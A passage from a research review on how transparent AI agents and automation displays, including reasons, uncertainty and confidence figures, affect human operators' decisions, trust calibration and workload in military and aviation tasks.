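In the first experiment, giving a reason made people better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more sceptical. If the no-reason group had kept its sensitivity of 1.4 and raised its threshold until it accepted as little wrong advice as the reason group, it would have rejected about 3.8 pieces of right advice. The reason group rejected only 1.1. The no-reason group in the second experiment was more sceptical than the one in the first, rejecting 3.75 pieces of right advice, but had almost the same sensitivity.

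The harm from adding the time could be mostly a shift in bias towards agreeing. If the reason group had kept its sensitivity of 2.2 but accepted as much wrong advice as the group that saw the time, it would have rejected about 0.2 pieces of right advice. The group that saw the time rejected 0.75, with a standard error of 0.38, so the two figures are not clearly different. Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar shift, but accuracy also improved.

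A bias towards accepting the agent's advice is not necessarily complacency. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, so anyone who could not work out what "four hours" implied had a sensible reason to accept the change. If ambiguity makes people choose whichever option seems safer, it should also make them reject more proposals that look dangerous. The second experiment did not support this idea, since people who saw the times accepted slightly more advice, both right and wrong, than those who saw only the reasons.

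Overload is another possible explanation. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, conclude from eye movements and decisions that people given the most information were probably overwhelmed and that those given none of the agent's reasoning were probably complacent. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, link increased effort to increased complacency.

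Overload does not explain the first experiment's results well. Average effort ratings were nearly the same, at 71 with the reason alone and 72 with the time added. People who saw the time reported less time pressure (46, compared with 62) and less frustration (34, compared with 49). They also found just as many targets and answered questions about their surroundings better. Wright and colleagues suspect that these people were neglecting the route decisions to watch their surroundings, which would be complacency in the usual sense.

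Overload is more plausible in the second experiment, where the fullest message had three hazards, three weights and three times. People who saw it found 40 targets on average, compared with 48 for those who saw the reasons without times (p = 0.052). But the group with the fullest message also reported the lowest workload of the three groups.

Seeing the agent's reasoning might also lead operators to neglect what they already know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted hiring decisions before and after seeing an AI's recommendation, which came with no, brief or extensive reasoning. A convoy operator might similarly give too much weight to a precise-looking "1 hr" and too little to the commander's message that the road is clear. If operators chose a route before seeing RoboLeader's advice, researchers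 could tell whether the advice had changed a correct decision or the operator had never known the right answer.

### What groups of twenty can establish

Each participant saw only one version of the messages, so nobody could carry a habit from one version to another. But differences between people add noise to the comparison. With 20 people per group, an experiment has only about a one in three chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation between two groups.

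The main effects in the first experiment were large enough to detect, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the time runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 extra acceptances of wrong advice, out of six. The p-value of 0.016 is just below 0.017, the threshold after correcting for three comparisons. The finding needs replication, which *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* does not provide because it appears to report the same experiment.

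The second experiment is weak evidence that reasons don't help informed operators. The group that saw no reasons accepted only one wrong recommendation on average, so reasons could not have reduced that number by two, as they did in the first experiment. Reasons could still have reduced the number of correct recommendations that operators rejected, but they did not.

The groups also happened to differ in complacency potential, which averaged 39 among people who saw the reasons without times and 35 among those who saw no reasons. Across the experiment, each additional point was associated with 0.28 fewer correct decisions. On that basis, the group with reasons should have made about 1.1 fewer correct decisions than the no-reason group, but it made 0.1 more. This difference in complacency potential may therefore have hidden a benefit almost as large as the 1.6 extra correct decisions in the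 first experiment. The adjustment is rough because the relation between questionnaire scores and performance is uncertain.

Comparisons between the two experiments are even weaker, because Wright and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one experiment or the other, and they changed both the map and RoboLeader's explanations.

### Information an operator can act on

The map and the commander's messages contained everything participants needed to choose every route correctly without RoboLeader's advice. The phrase "Dense fog" was still useful because it showed them which message to look for.

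Operators could not tell from the time of report where to look. It could help them only if they compared it with the age of the commander's message, and the display did not make that comparison. Barnes and colleagues call the extra information superfluous, but operators can safely ignore an item only if they know it is superfluous.

The same item could be valuable in another situation. If RoboLeader has a four-hour-old report of fog and the commander has sent nothing about it, the report's age is a good reason to send the drone ahead to look. If the commander reported ten minutes ago that the fog had cleared, a more useful display would show the two reports side by side: "Fog reported 4 hours ago. Commander reported clear 10 minutes ago."

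Wright and colleagues' explanation would be fairly easy to test. One group could see only the reason, a second could also see the time of each report without guidance, and a third could see both and be taught to prefer the more recent report. If ambiguity caused the harm, the third group should accept less wrong advice than the second. If the extra information overloads people instead, the instruction should help much less.

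## Displaying uncertainty and confidence

RoboLeader's time of report hinted that its information might be out of date, but left convoy operators to work out how much that mattered. A display can express doubt more directly, provided that the operator knows what the doubt is about. An agent that recommends sending drone 2 to inspect a boat may be uncertain about three different things:

| What is uncertain | What the display might show | What the operator can do |
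|---|---|---|
| The world | "Wind over the bay unknown, assumed light" | Compare the assumption with other reports |
| A projection | "Arrives in 6 to 12 minutes" | Decide whether 12 minutes would be too late |
| The recommendation | "60% confident that drone 2 is the best choice" | Decide how carefully to check |

An agent can be confident in its recommendation but uncertain about its projections, or the reverse. If it projects that drone 2 will arrive in 6 to 12 minutes and drone 5 in 20 to 25, the projections are imprecise, but drone 2 will clearly arrive first. If it projects that both will arrive in 8 to 9 minutes, the projections are precise, but the agent can't determine which drone will arrive first.

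Tatasciore and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about the environment from confidence in advice. A warning that fog may slow a vehicle concerns one input, and the operator still has to work out whether it changes the best choice. A confidence figure covers the whole recommendation but doesn't show where it might be wrong. The uncertainty displays in IMPACT showed doubts and assumptions about the environment, so the better decisions people made with them are not evidence that confidence figures help.

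### Numbers, words and graphics

A percentage is the simplest way to express uncertainty, but people often misread it. In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues found the research on formats far from clear, but drew four principles from it. Designers should consider ranges instead of single probabilities, use graphics when operators need to compare uncertainties, describe military outcomes as chances of success, and train users to interpret the display, especially for extreme values.

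Operators need training to interpret extreme values because a rise in the probability of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although the risk of failure falls from one in 20 to one in 100. The odds change from 19:1 to 99:1. Cha and colleagues note that a rise from 50% to 55% changes the odds much less, from 1:1 to 1.22:1. An operator comparing two very safe routes could therefore overlook a large difference in risk.

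The advice to describe outcomes as successes comes from research on framing. People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss but prefer a certain gain to a risky larger one, so they may choose differently when a display gives a 20% chance of losing a vehicle than when it gives an 80% chance of getting it back. Describing outcomes as successes replaces one bias with another, and it makes differences between high success rates harder to notice. A rise from 95% to 99% looks small, but a drop in the failure rate from 5% to 1% is clearly fivefold. It would be safer to show both rates, such as "99 in 100 return, 1 in 100 lost."

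That wording also uses frequencies, which some researchers recommend over probabilities, though the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which frequencies helped people combine probabilities correctly and another in which people given frequencies still made the usual errors.

Words such as "likely" may convey uncertainty nearly as well as numbers. Cha and colleagues cite research by Bisantz, who concluded that people sort uncertainty into a few categories. When probabilities were moderate, people given numbers made decisions no better than those of people given words, and sometimes worse. The main risk is that two people may understand a word differently, so users need to learn what each category means.

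Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which people did better with alarms that had three states ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") than with alarms that had two. But when people judged whether a picture had more blue or orange dots, Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from grading an aid's advice by certainty, either as a rating, a percentage or odds. The results may differ because participants in the alarm experiments had a second task, which left them less time to check for themselves.

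Colour can summarise the reliability of an agent's sources. Rovira and colleagues, whose work Chen and colleagues describe, used green, yellow and red for information such as travel time and exposure to threats, based on sensor quality and the age of the information. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people with this display than among those without it. A similar display could have helped the convoy operators, who saw the age of a report but not its significance.

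Graphics can also show a range directly. For example, a projected path might widen or blur with distance as the vehicle's future position becomes less certain. Bass and colleagues drew limits around the speed and heading of aircraft in a display for automated air traffic control. These limits worked better than a single probability, even one shown with the logic behind it. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy. Riveiro and colleagues tested another air traffic display, which used red circles to mark uncertainty about position and the thickness of a yellow line to mark uncertainty about sensor data. Operators who saw these markings needed fewer attempts to identify a threat.

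Finger and Bisantz used degraded icons to show uncertainty. Participants had to decide whether an object was friendly (a dove) or hostile (a skull and crossbones), and the icon became less distinct as the classification became less certain. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than people who also saw probabilities, so adding a number may distract from a picture that is already clear.

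Opacity is a less precise way to show uncertainty. In the second IMPACT experiment, a faded vehicle could mean that its capabilities or its arrival time was uncertain, and the operator had to read the text to find out which. The squad robot's display used opacity more precisely, to show a range in very little space. One solid square and one faint square beside a battery meant that the robot would certainly use one unit of power and might use a second.

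### An icing aid with changing confidence

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a well-known aviation test of changing confidence information. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion flight simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its continually updated confidence.

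Pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response if it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, they were less likely to follow wrong advice too, but a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

This strategy made sense because the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when its confidence was low. If there were only two possible responses, a pilot who rejected all low-confidence advice would be right in 75% of those cases.

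If an aid is choosing between two options and its first choice is probably wrong, it should recommend the other one. The low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so switching would have made it right 75% of the time. Some of the benefit of the confidence display may therefore have come from letting pilots correct a fault that the designers could have removed. Giving low-confidence advice is more reasonable when there are several options, since the best of four plans may have only a 40% chance of being right.

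### Labels that changed decisions but not accuracy

In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues on choosing between uncrewed vehicles, even the less confident advice was usually right. Of the 131 students, 67 saw a confidence label with each recommendation. They learned in training that "somewhat confident" meant a 60% chance of being right and "highly confident" meant 90%, and the aid's advice was right at exactly those rates. Overall, the aid was right 75% of the time.

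Labelling advice "highly confident" rather than "somewhat confident" made participants more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 91% of right advice with the higher label and 87% with the lower one, and rejected 64% and 74% of wrong advice, respectively. They also decided more slowly and reported a higher workload when the advice had the lower label.

Yet people who saw the labels did no better overall than the 64 who did not. People without labels accepted an average of 88% of correct advice and rejected an average of 73% of wrong advice. The table applies each group's average rates to 100 missions.

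| Correct decisions | "Somewhat confident" (30 right, 20 wrong) | "Highly confident" (45 right, 5 wrong) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, with labels | 26.1 | 41.0 | 67.1 |
| Right advice accepted, without labels | 26.4 | 39.6 | 66.0 |
| Wrong advice rejected, with labels | 14.8 | 3.2 | 18.0 |
| Wrong advice rejected, without labels | 14.6 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| **All correct, with labels** | **40.9** | **44.2** | **85.1** |
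| **All correct, without labels** | **41.0** | **43.3** | **84.3** |

When the aid's confidence was lower, people who saw labels rejected slightly more wrong advice but also slightly more right advice, so they gained nothing. When its confidence was high, they accepted more of both kinds. The total difference was less than one mission in 100. Most of the shift came from the higher label, which made people more willing to agree. The lower label hardly made them more sceptical than people who saw no label.

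Even perfect use of the labels would not have helped much. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, an ideal operator with roughly the participants' sensitivity (a d′ of 1.9) would get about 88 missions right with labels and 86 without. Participants were about as sceptical of the less confident advice as they should have been, but much too sceptical of the highly confident advice.

The confidence labels affected decisions in much the same way at low and high transparency. The evidence for this is weaker for highly confident advice, because each participant saw only ten wrong recommendations with that label. The researchers had expected low confidence to prompt people to study the display, which should have helped most when the display was detailed.

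Participants had no other task, so they had time to check every recommendation. The labels could be much more useful to someone who has time to check only half. At the rates in the table, an operator who checked a random half and accepted the rest would make about 80 correct decisions. One who checked only the half labeled less confident would make about 86. But this operator would miss all five errors in the highly confident advice, which is dangerous if any of them could be catastrophic.

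### What confidence must add to the operator's judgement

The odds that the aid was right were 3:1 overall. Suppose an operator notices an oddity in the plan that is four times as likely to appear when the advice is wrong. The odds fall to 3:4, so the operator should reject the plan. But a "highly confident" label was three times as common with right advice as with wrong advice. If the plan also carries that label, the odds rise to 9:4 and the operator should accept it. If the oddity were 20 times as likely with wrong advice, the odds would be 9:20 with the label, and the operator should reject the plan.

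Multiplying the odds like this works only if the label adds information the operator has not already used. In the experiment it did, because the researchers assigned the labels at random within the correct advice and within the incorrect advice. A real agent's confidence will often depend on things the operator can also see. If fog lowers the agent's confidence and the operator has already marked the plan down for it, lowering the odds again would count the fog twice. Confidence is more useful when it reflects something the operator cannot easily judge, such as poor sensor data or how close the second-best plan came to the best one.

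A confidence figure can be accurate on average and still be hard to combine with a person's own judgement. In this invented example, an agent estimates the chance that a road is safe, and the operator thinks it looks safe half the time:

| Actual chance that the road is safe | Agent's estimate: 60% | Agent's estimate: 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Looks safe to the operator | 85% | 75% |
| Looks dangerous to the operator | 35% | 85% |
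| **Average** | **60%** | **80%** |

Both of the agent's estimates are correct on average. But suppose the operator will use a road only if it has at least an 80% chance of being safe. When the road looks safe, the operator should use it if the agent's estimate is 60% and avoid it if the estimate is 80%, a rule few people would discover.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows mathematically that even a rational user may fail to find the best policy for using an agent's confidence estimates. It proposes a condition called alignment, which requires that an outcome's actual probability not fall when the agent and the person both become more confident in it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment lets users learn the best policy more efficiently.

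Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from it. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers biased which cards participants saw to vary how well its confidence aligned with their own.

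When their first guess was not the best one, people in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. This is good evidence that alignment matters, but adjusting the AI's confidence after the fact to improve alignment in the worst group brought a gain of only about two points.

### Checking the agent's confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Nine in ten of the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers check this by grouping the agent's recommendations by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that were correct.

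Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model chose open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and estimated its chance for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained:

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
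|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine problems, but its estimates implied that it would solve about 54. Expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of problems in each group. Here it is 51 percentage points.

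The estimates were still useful for ranking problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. An overconfident planner might similarly help an operator decide which plans to check first, even though its 80% should not be taken literally. Designers could also replace the stated figure with the observed success rate, but they would need many more cases, since the top group contained only one problem.

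An agent can also be calibrated without being informative. If it is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence, its confidence reports are no more useful than its overall reliability rate.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. An agent that always gives 75% scores 0.1875. The 60% and 90% labels in the 2024 vehicle experiment would score 0.165, only a modest improvement.

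Checking whether a military agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy takes a lot of data. If an agent is right 90% of the time, its observed accuracy over 50 recommendations could easily be from about 82% to 98%. Measuring its accuracy to within three percentage points takes nearly 400 recommendations made with the same stated confidence, under conditions like those of the mission.

Even a calibrated agent can't account for a particular message it has never received. In IMPACT, for example, a confidence figure based on the agent's own data could have stayed high when its plan was wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that confidence information becomes a problem in such cases because people rely on it.

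### Confidence from current AI models

If a planning aid uses a large language model, designers can prompt the model to state its confidence. Studies from 2026 suggest that designers should test these statements before showing them to anyone.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. For example, when guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they estimated a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. This pattern is a serious weakness in a warning system, because operators most need a warning when the problem is hard.

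Models built for step-by-step reasoning had an average calibration error of 3.7 percentage points across the lifespan questions, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models. But a strong reasoning model can still be badly overconfident on a difficult task, as the newer ChatGPT model was when it estimated its chances in geometry.

Calibration also varies widely between models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best (lowest) Brier score was 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence each time. One of the newest models had the worst score, so a designer cannot assume that updating the model will improve the confidence display.

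People often don't notice when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of the people whose AI was overconfident recognised this, as did 29% of those whose AI was underconfident.

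The overconfident AI raised the misuse rate from 28% to 41%, and the underconfident one raised the disuse rate from 73% to 83%. People's accuracy improved over their first guesses by 12 percentage points with the calibrated AI and by about seven with the other two.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low and gave them feedback on its performance. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Participants misused the overconfident AI less, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. Correcting the confidence figures before anyone sees them is therefore better than warning people that the figures are wrong.

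More detailed uncertainty information does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong half the time. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step made them less likely to check other sources. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

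*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, but its effect depended considerably on the quality of the explanation. In the vehicle experiment, by contrast, the labels had much the same effect with both displays. The results may differ because a written explanation can be persuasive in itself, while the vehicle display mainly showed calculations that people could check.

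Some researchers have tried to compensate for how people interpret probabilities. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people made better decisions when a calibrated model had an extra layer based on prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and losses. It also cites research in which people did better when an AI overstated its confidence. Exaggeration might have helped in the vehicle experiment too, because participants were too sceptical of advice that was right 90% of the time. But operators who discovered the exaggeration might stop believing the display. Designers could instead show the record behind the label, such as "45 of the last 50 recommendations like this were right", and let operators practise using it.

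## Whether transparency adds workload or slows decisions

In 2014, Chen and colleagues predicted that a fuller display would raise workload because it takes more effort to read. They also predicted that designers could offset part of the increase by having the agent do some of the operator's calculations and by using integrated displays.

A display adds reading time but can save thinking time. Suppose it adds eight items that take half a second each to read, or four seconds in all. The operator decides two seconds sooner if the items replace three calculations that take two seconds each, but four seconds later if they replace none. A rise, a fall or no change in decision time would therefore fit the prediction, unless researchers work out beforehand how much reading time the display adds and how much thinking time it saves.

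In most experiments, rated workload has not risen with transparency. Decision times are less consistent.

### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched three research databases for experiments published between January 2000 and early January 2021. They looked for papers whose keywords combined a term for automation, a term such as "transparency" or "observability", and a term such as "workload" or "human performance". Of the 1,575 papers left after removing duplicates, they kept 59 based on the title and abstract, and 17 after reading those in full. Nine of the 17 concerned military tasks, and the oldest dated from 2014, the year of the Army model.

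The effects on workload and speed varied with what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Speed with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an agent's proposals | 6 | No change found | Slower in one, faster in two, unchanged in one |
| Supervising an agent and stepping in | 5 | Lower in three, higher in one | Faster in at least two |
| Only watching an agent | 6 | Higher in one, lower in one | Unchanged in one |

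Neither of the two increases in workload is very convincing. In one study, people's eyes rested longer on a squad robot display with more symbols, which may mean that they were working harder or that there was more to look at. In the other, people steered a robot back onto its track when it strayed, and their NASA-TLX workload scores rose mainly because they rated physical demand higher. The researchers suggested that participants had experienced the extra reading as physical work, but the higher rating on this one scale out of six could also be due to chance.

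Four papers reported a decrease. One covered control room operators in a simulated nuclear plant, another covered an automated wingman that told pilots how it would support them, and the other two covered similar experiments on managing several uncrewed aircraft. The last two seem to come from the same team, so they may not be fully independent.

Counting significant results in this way can make increases in workload look rarer than they are. Suppose ten experiments each have a one in four chance of detecting a real increase. There is a 53% chance that two or fewer will detect it. But if transparency generally increased workload, four papers would be very unlikely to find a significant decrease. The counts are therefore good evidence against a general increase in workload, but much weaker evidence against an increase in particular tasks.

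Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, with mixed results that depended partly on how it was measured. In one experiment on helicopters working with uncrewed aircraft, awareness improved with transparency when measured by freezing the simulation and asking participants questions, but not when measured by participants' own ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

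Performance improved more clearly. In three of the four studies that scored decisions on an agent's proposals, people accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones with more transparency, and van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which decisions became less accurate. However, their review does not describe the convoy study, in which operators accepted more wrong advice when RoboLeader added a time of report to its reason. The review also left out technical reports, and 12 of its 17 studies tested students or other people without expertise in the task. In two of the four studies with experts, which were about self-driving cars, the expert participants were car drivers.

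In a 2017 review, Bhaskara concluded that transparency did not seem to affect response time or workload, but every experiment in the review came from the Army's work on IMPACT, the squad robot and the convoy. The evidence Bhaskara cited for this conclusion did not include the second IMPACT experiment, in which people responded more slowly with the fullest display.

Van de Merwe and colleagues appear to summarise a 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, which covered five experiments and found early signs that transparency made people use automation more accurately. The review also raised the possibility that transparency increases workload, based on pupil diameter in one study. Pupil size isn't consistent evidence of higher workload, though, since operators in the convoy experiments had smaller pupils when RoboLeader gave reasons. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson's review from the same year also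 covered five experiments, two of which were in the review by Bhaskara and colleagues.

Researchers often cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, along with the 2020 and 2022 reviews, as evidence that transparency can improve decisions without slowing them or adding workload. The three publications probably share many experiments, because van de Merwe and colleagues found so few that met their criteria. They should therefore count as overlapping summaries of one small literature rather than three independent confirmations.

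Rajabiyazdi's separate meta-analysis of ten studies was less favourable and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because if some displays help and others do nothing, the average across ten studies can be too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But a designer who accepts slower decisions in exchange for better ones needs evidence that the particular display improves decisions.

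### Professional navigators understood more but took longer

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested how 34 ship navigators interpreted displays from an autonomous system that plans how to avoid other vessels and shallow water. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four versions of the display differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

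Awareness improved with transparency, and workload did not increase. But when the display also showed the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and what it planned to do.

This makes sense if the reasoning did not save the navigators any work. A navigator can see that the system plans to turn to starboard just by finding the planned turn on the screen. Lines and symbols that explain the turn give the navigator more to search through. They become useful when the navigator has to judge whether the turn is a good idea.

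Complex traffic made navigators less aware of the situation, increased their workload and slowed them down, whichever display they had. Transparency protected only their understanding of the system's reasoning from the effects of complexity. This is encouraging but partly expected, because people should find it easier to answer questions about an agent's reasons when the reasons are on the screen.

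Whether the extra time matters depends on how long the operator has. Two ships six nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots will meet in 12 minutes, so another six seconds spent on the display uses less than 1% of the time available. For a soldier who must answer within 15 seconds, six seconds is 40% of the available time. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying their findings to time-critical tasks.

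How often operators must make decisions also matters. In the second convoy experiment, operators took an average of 12.5 seconds per decision when RoboLeader gave reasons and 10.9 seconds when it did not. With six decisions in half an hour, the difference adds up to about ten seconds, which is negligible. But if a new plan arrived every 12 seconds, the extra time would cause operators who could otherwise just keep up to fall further and further behind.

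### Short deadlines and competing tasks

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send. With the shorter deadline, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency made them more accurate, but it did not reduce the shorter deadline's harmful effects.

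A detailed display can be worth keeping when time is short, even if it does not reduce the accuracy lost to time pressure. Suppose that accuracy with a simple display falls from 80% to 74% under time pressure, and with a detailed display from 85% to 79%. Both groups lose six points, so transparency has not offset the time pressure, but the detailed display is still five points better at either deadline. A designer should simplify the display only if that advantage disappears or reverses, which might happen with a five-second deadline even if it does not with a 12-second one.

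The same research group found that transparency also did not offset the effect of additional tasks. This is a more serious limitation for military use, because an operator who supervises several vehicles nearly always has other tasks.

*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* is more discouraging. It found that transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance in a demanding, constantly changing task. People did better with the automated aid than without it, but worse than the aid would have done alone. When the researchers abruptly took the aid away, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. They had apparently benefited mainly from following a fairly accurate aid, which left them little use for an explanation of its advice.

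The study suggests that transparency may be less useful in dynamic tasks generally. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it, because a task can differ from those in the usual vehicle-selection experiments in many ways besides how fast it changes.

Transparency can still help when demand is high. In *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload*, people worked with an assistant that assigned uncrewed vehicles and a system that kept ships in position. Workload rose with the number of agents, but as the agents became more transparent, workload fell and awareness and performance improved. When people have several agents to follow, reading about what each is doing may take less effort than guessing.

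### An Army experiment with a puzzling result

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested transparency on 24 military aviators doing four tasks at once (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*). The aviators kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, responded to warning lights, managed fuel and changed radio settings when they heard their callsign. Software could take over any of the four tasks when it estimated that an aviator's workload was too high. In some sessions it did so automatically, and in others it only suggested the change.

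The transparent version added a panel that graphed the aviator's estimated workload, showed the thresholds at which the software would step in, and offered some controls over how it made its choices. Without the panel, aviators saw only a row of switches.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload (p = 0.002) by making aviators worse at multitasking and monitoring the lights. They recommend hiding it by default in demanding phases of flight. But the averages they report seem to point the other way. The table below combines the sessions with automatic and suggested changes, and restores the original direction of scores that Vogl and colleagues had reversed:

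| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload ratings during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Increase in pupil diameter | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning light score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Fuel management score | 80.1 | 78.4 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

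Unless the averages are mislabelled, the aviators multitasked better with the panel and did slightly better on the warning lights. Their pupils also widened less, which usually indicates less effort. The p-value comes from a test of all the workload measures together, so it can show that the measures differed between displays, but not which display was harder to use.

The awareness results have a similar conflict. Vogl and colleagues report better comprehension and projection without the panel, but the averages support only the comprehension result. The experiment is valuable for its trained participants and realistic number of competing tasks, but it is poor evidence that transparency raised their workload until someone resolves the discrepancy.

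Even if the cost is real, it might not apply to other transparency displays. The panel showed aviators information about themselves and about when the software would step in, which is closer to Lyons's "human state model" than to an explanation of why an agent recommends one route over another.

### How workload ratings can miss a change

In the navigator experiment and the second IMPACT experiment, participants took longer when they had more information but did not report a higher workload. One likely reason is that they could set their own pace. Someone who reads twice as much in twice the time need not work harder at any moment, and the NASA-TLX mostly measures how hard the work felt. Under a firm deadline, an operator with more to read has to hurry, skip something or answer late.

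In the 2024 vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, by contrast, greater transparency made correct decisions faster and lowered workload ratings. The detailed graph did part of the participants' arithmetic. Using the same kind of task, Gegoff and colleagues also found faster decisions and lower workload with a high rather than medium amount of extra information. In their earlier paper, they noted that most studies had found decisions to be faster or no slower with transparency. These findings are reassuring for displays that work things out for the operator, but not for displays that mainly add text.

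People can also keep their workload down by ignoring the added information, though they then lose its benefit. In the first squad robot experiment, no one with the fullest display mentioned its projections as useful. If they barely looked at the projections, the unchanged workload scores are weak evidence of how much effort it takes to read them.

The NASA-TLX questionnaire may not be sensitive enough to detect a moderate change in workload. If a display raises mental demand by 12 points out of 100 and leaves the other five scales unchanged, the unweighted average rises by only two points. In the aviator experiment, individual scores typically differed from the average by nearly ten points. With that much variation, researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. They would need far fewer if each person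 used both displays, but many experiments would still miss the difference.

Fallon, Blaha and colleagues, in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, propose measuring how efficiently people process information instead of asking how hard they worked. A capacity coefficient compares the speed at which people finish under an added load with the speed expected without a cost. A simplified version shows the idea. Let S(t) be the share of decisions still unfinished after t seconds, and let

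H(t) = −ln S(t)

The coefficient is H(t) with the fuller display divided by H(t) with the simpler one. If 30% of decisions are unfinished after ten seconds with the simpler display and 50% with the fuller one, the coefficient is 0.69/1.20, or about 0.58. A value of 1 would mean the extra information had not slowed people down.

The coefficient uses the full distribution of decision times, so it can reveal when a display slows only the difficult decisions. It can't show whether the extra time was useful. An operator who takes longer because they have found an error in the plan will look less efficient than one who accepts the plan at a glance. Fallon and colleagues demonstrated the method with data from one participant, so their work does not yet show how much transparency usually slows decisions.

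### Where the cost appears

Many laboratory tasks leave people with attention to spare. An operator who is busy for 40 seconds of every minute can spend ten more on a display without neglecting anything, and may rate the workload about the same. An operator who is busy for 55 seconds has to take some of those ten seconds from another task. The effect may then be a missed figure on a camera feed rather than a higher workload rating or a worse decision about the plan.

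Skraaning and Jamieson ran three nuclear control room experiments, which van de Merwe and colleagues include in their review. The first two tested automation of individual plant components. The researchers put information about the automation beside the components on the operators' existing displays, and added some dedicated screens and, in the second experiment, spoken messages. Operators found the work less complex and responded faster to faults.

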